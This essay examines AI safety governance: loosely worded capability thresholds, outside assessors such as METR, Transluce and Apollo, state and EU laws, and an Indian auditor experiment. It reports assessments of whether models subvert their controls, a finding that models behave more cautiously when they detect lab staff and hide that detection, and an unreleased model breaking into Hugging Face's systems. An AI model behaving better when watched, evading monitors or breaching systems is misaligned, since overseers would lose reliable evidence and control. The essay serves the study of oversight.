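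Fixed tests also become outdated quickly. In August 2024, GPT-4o completed an average of fewer than 2 of the 32 steps on the simulated network, though with a smaller budget. By April 2026, the best models averaged 22. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the UK AI Security Institute's harder network in every completed run. The proposed cyber trigger would now probably apply to every leading model. It could still be used to require basic safeguards for all of them, but not to identify the ones that needed more.

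As a partial remedy, legislators could define the harm and the baseline in law and leave the test to a technical document that experts revise often. A threshold of fifty deaths will mean the same thing in five years, but a simulated network used as a test may be obsolete in six months. Existing review schedules are too slow for tests. ISO reviews its standards every five years. California requires yearly recommendations, starting by January 2027, on whether to update its law's definitions of covered models and developers, but the law does not specify any tests.

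Critics can also object that exact figures make estimates look more certain than they are. Given the uncertainty about existing cybercrime alone, the $67.9 billion figure could be a fifth as large or twice as large. The paper also gives two estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack on a large company would succeed, 60% from the simulation and 8.4% from multiplying the chances at each stage. The researchers call this sevenfold gap an open question. They could have conveyed the uncertainty better by running simulations over the full range of inputs, which they postponed.

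Still, because the inputs are printed, a reader can see that benefits to defence are missing or recalculate the harm from existing criminals. Nobody can check Google DeepMind's phrase "severe scale" in this way. A number does more harm when a company or regulator treats a rough estimate as a precise limit, which the researchers warn against.

The last objection is that a company with a stricter threshold could relax it to the common floor and still claim to meet the industry's standard. This is a realistic concern for AI research, where the proposed floor is much higher than the threshold Anthropic has already declared met. The Frontier Model Forum has suggested that developers could commit to safeguards as strict as the current level across the industry. This would prevent companies from falling behind but would not give them a reason to improve.

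A floor would still help where a company has no threshold, as is the case with Anthropic for cyberattacks. There is also some evidence that a legal definition can broaden a company's coverage. OpenAI used the legal figure of 50 deaths in its framework for regulators and kept its Preparedness Framework in force, so the lower figure added to what the company had to consider.

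## Outside assessors and legal requirements

An outside assessor can check that a developer followed its own safety criterion, judge whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, or write the criterion. These three jobs limit a developer's leeway by very different amounts, though people call all of them auditing.

### Checking, judging and writing

In the invented trial, 28% of novices succeeded without a model and 40% with it. The developer's framework sets a threshold for models that "significantly help" novices, and the developer decides that this model is below it. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer ran the trial it had promised, had the right executive approve the verdict, and published the verdict. If so, the developer passes. It would also have passed with the opposite verdict, because the framework's wording permits both.

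A reviewer who judges the evidence can go further and object that the trial does not support a confident "no", because with 50 people in each group it could not exclude a rise of 30 percentage points. But if the developer replies that a 12-point rise is not significant help, no fact settles the disagreement. If an outsider had written the criterion before the trial and required the developer to rule out a 10-point rise, only one verdict would have been possible, even if the company's own staff did the arithmetic.

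An earlier example had three defensible readings of a criterion, each with an independent 50% chance of putting a model over the threshold. The same example can show how much each job changes.

| What the outsider does | When the model counts as over the threshold | How often that happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three readings put it over | 12.5% |
| Checks compliance, accepting any defensible reading | All three readings put it over | 12.5% |
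| Judges the evidence and can overrule the developer | At least two readings put it over | 50% |
| Writes the criterion | The one reading fixed in advance puts it over | 50% |

In the example, the compliance auditor does not change the figure, however honest and well informed the auditor is. The reviewer does as well as the person who writes the criterion, but only because the example gives the reviewer the power to overrule the developer. If the reviewer can only publish an opinion, the figure stays at 12.5% unless the developer acts on it.

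Compliance checks are still worth having because some failures don't depend on how a commitment is worded. An auditor who compared Anthropic's promise to run biological-weapons classifiers with the traffic the classifiers covered could have found the eleven-month gap. But when the wording is disputed, an auditor has to interpret it before checking compliance. An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, would first have had to decide what OpenAI's sentence about long-range autonomy meant.

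### METR's terms at Anthropic

Most outside work on Anthropic's verdicts has consisted of reviewing evidence, and METR did much of it on terms that changed during 2026. In its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also assessed the five passages that Anthropic had removed, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about part of one passage. Readers cannot judge redactions themselves, so an opinion from someone who has seen the text is useful.

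Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days of access to the model. METR was not paid. It drafted a summary for the system card, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final text. METR's approval gives some assurance that any edits did not distort its findings, but readers cannot see what Anthropic changed, if anything.

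Anthropic did not use its veto over the August review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but the veto still affects how to interpret the reviews that are published. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three unfavourable ones, the public would see seven favourable reviews and have no way of knowing about the others.

Anthropic replaced these terms in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators who have expertise in testing advanced models, hold no equity in the company, and do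 not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR's assessment of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research shows what the public gains from such access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

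Letting a developer redact an assessor's report is much less damaging than letting it veto the report, if the assessor can describe the gaps. Readers still had to trust METR about the redacted evidence, but METR has less to gain than Anthropic from a reassuring answer.

METR is unusually independent financially. It is funded mainly by donations, accepts no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. It does, however, receive significant free access to companies' models. It depends mainly on being invited, because Anthropic can decide whom to invite next time.

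### OpenAI's assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. The first three will study questions closely related to OpenAI's verdicts, such as whether models misbehave during training and whether the company's monitoring would detect it.

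Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an outside assessor's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI approves each of them. They can request further access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will report the requests and refusals. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, and the unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The announcement describes the arrangement as not comparable to employee-like access.

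Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it cannot publish results about any such model. This restriction is particularly serious because the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased. If Transluce found a similar danger in an internal model, the board committee would hear about it, but the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

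Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single clear case would refute. Another is that "strong evaluations" do not bring out subversion, and Apollo's answer will depend on what counts as strong.

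OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Conversations with employees may be the best source auditors have. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that they "need access to people, primarily".

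METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings.

Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said OpenAI's safety programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but he welcomes it because OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to choose any.

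### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute has more control over the questions it asks. It designed the simulated network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, using British government funding, and published the results. It still depended on OpenAI's cooperation because it tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

Even here, the criterion came from OpenAI's own framework. The institute reported that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, but its tests could not determine what OpenAI meant by "many" hardened critical systems.

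| Assessment | Who set the question | Who paid the assessors | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR and Anthropic agreed the subject | METR's donors | METR approved the text after Anthropic could edit it |
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment claims | Anthropic, whose report METR reviewed | METR's donors | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR on the pace of Anthropic's research | METR, within the agreed subject | METR's donors | METR, subject to redactions |
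| Transluce on OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce and OpenAI agreed the scope | Transluce | Transluce, subject to redactions and the ban on internal models |
| UK AI Security Institute on Astra | The institute | The British government | The institute |

In none of these cases did the outsider write the threshold.

### What the laws leave to the developer

California's SB 53 comes close to legally requiring developers to comply with their own criteria. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework.

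This arrangement makes precise promises risky. A company that commits to act if a model raises novices' success by 10 points can break the law by ignoring an 11-point rise. If it commits to act when a model helps "significantly", a prosecutor would first have to prove what the word means, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this could apply to a company's assessment of its own model. But it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, and a loose criterion makes an assessment easier to defend as reasonable.

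New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Incident reports do not depend on the developer's thresholds, so regulators may learn something from them that they would not learn from a framework.

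Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors will be able to check whether a company did what it promised, which outsiders often cannot do now. But to the extent that they measure the company against its own framework, they are checking compliance, and the company keeps the leeway that loosely defined criteria give it. A company may also revise its framework several times in a year, as Anthropic did in 2026, so an annual auditor would have to determine which version applied to each decision.

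The European Union has given a regulator the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. Signatories to the code of practice still choose their own risk tiers and safety margins, but the Commission, unlike METR, can act if it thinks the evidence does not support a verdict. A series of such decisions would gradually establish the criteria that the code leaves open.

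| Law | Who sets the capability thresholds | Who checks the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | The state, without a required audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | The state, without a required audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | An independent auditor every year from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | The developer, under the code | The Commission, which can test models and restrict them |

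### How much detail to require

California's approach has a serious rationale. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that policymakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk practices, because they have much of the expertise, and gives government ways to verify what they claim. It is partly meant to produce evidence for better laws later. On that view, a loose criterion is tolerable for a while if the state learns enough from how companies apply it.

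The report treats the level of detail required in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape California's policy for years. The state will have nothing to verify if it requires too little detail, but companies may have to keep running saturated tests to satisfy the law if it requires too much.

A regulator could avoid both problems by asking whether two competent auditors, given the same framework and test results, would reach the same verdict. The developer could still change its tests as models improved. A criterion such as "significantly help" would fail this standard. A rule that counts a model as over the threshold unless the developer can exclude a ten-point rise would come much closer to meeting it, whichever laboratory task the developer used. California could try this out cheaply by giving several auditors an existing framework and an invented set of results.

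Singer and colleagues write that, beyond SB 53, California will need a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem, better reporting of serious incidents, and a way to address the possible automation of AI research.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord. Six companies signed it, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists four layers of protection: internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It notes that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

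The accord has had some effect. Anthropic cited it when announcing METR's new access, and OpenAI presented its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. But Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company can therefore satisfy it with an audit of almost any quality. Schellman sells AI audits and would profit from stricter requirements for accredited auditors, so her remedy deserves more caution than her description of the gap.

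Developers have begun to set their own terms for outside assessment. Anthropic wrote its own definition of an independent evaluator. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, a week before the accord, OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that a verdict was wrong, because customers may be relying on the verdict in the meantime.

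"Independent assessment" is therefore also a loosely defined criterion, and the companies being assessed are writing the definitions. Some outsiders are writing competing definitions. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. AVERI, an auditing institute led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has defined four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

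A standards body could choose among these definitions and perhaps set common thresholds. Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the voluntary safety pact as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The board's value would depend on who sits on it and whether its decisions are binding. If companies supplied most of the members and could ignore the results, the board would resemble the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed that "significantly" mattered but not on what it meant.

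### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers much firmer evidence on how to make auditors independent. Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an annual pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

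In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements. The remaining plants kept hiring auditors in the usual way.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. The repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors missed about 88% of the plants over the limit. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement.

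Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully on plants in the treatment group, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

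The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the change in payment alone. This matters for AI because METR and Transluce already take no money from developers but work under few of the experiment's other conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors, OpenAI approves the individual staff, and nobody routinely sends a second team to repeat part of the work. A regulator that copied the Gujarat design would assign assessors from an approved list, pay them from a fund that all developers paid into, and have another organisation repeat a random sample of their tests.

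Gujarat also limited particulates to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air, so the technicians could show that an auditor was wrong and the regulator could pay for accuracy. If the rule had banned "significant" pollution, two honest auditors could have taken the same reading and disagreed about whether the plant complied. Repeat tests can catch an assessor who misreports an AI model's score, but they can't establish whether the score amounts to "meaningful uplift".

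### Whether outside assessment can grow

Few people can do this work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. METR's website lists 27 technical staff, but teams of six at each of the six companies that signed the accord would need 36, not counting staff for METR's other research.

People also move between the institutions that are supposed to check one another. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves spread scarce expertise and don't imply bad faith, but an assessor who might later want a job at a company has a reason to assess it leniently. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off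 periods, which could help if the periods are long enough.

Capture can also happen socially. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding evaluators among a company's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo made the same point with the example of auditors who enjoy Friday drinks with the people they are auditing. But both he and the developers think assessors need to talk to staff, and the closeness that gives assessors information also makes criticism harder. Rotating teams would reduce the attachment but waste some of the knowledge each team had built up. With random assignment, as in Gujarat, assessors would at least not lose their next job because of a harsh report.

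Technical methods may reduce some of the problems that secrecy causes. MINT Research describes tests that use secure computation to let an assessor run confidential questions on a developer's model without showing the developer the questions. In one biosecurity test, the secure computation took just over a minute. Such methods keep developers from training on the test and let them grant access without handing over their models. They help less in cases like METR's assessment, where the confidential material was the company's own data about its research.

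In August 2026, Transluce found that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they identified the user as an employee of an AI lab, though the effect was small on average. An embedded assessor using a company account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows when they have identified the user, which makes the problem harder to detect.

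None of these limits is unique to AI, and money, time and better rules could reduce most of them. But a better auditor does not help when the criterion is empty. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, which required audits but apparently had too narrow a scope to change employers' behaviour much. Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is so immature.

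However, assessors need not wait for the science. A financial auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence declines to give an opinion, and investors treat that as a warning. An AI assessor could likewise report that a criterion permits either verdict on the results, list the readings that lead to each, and decline to endorse the one the company chose. METR came close to this when it said it was "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold in July. A developer that received such a report would have to publicly defend its reading or write a criterion that allowed only one.
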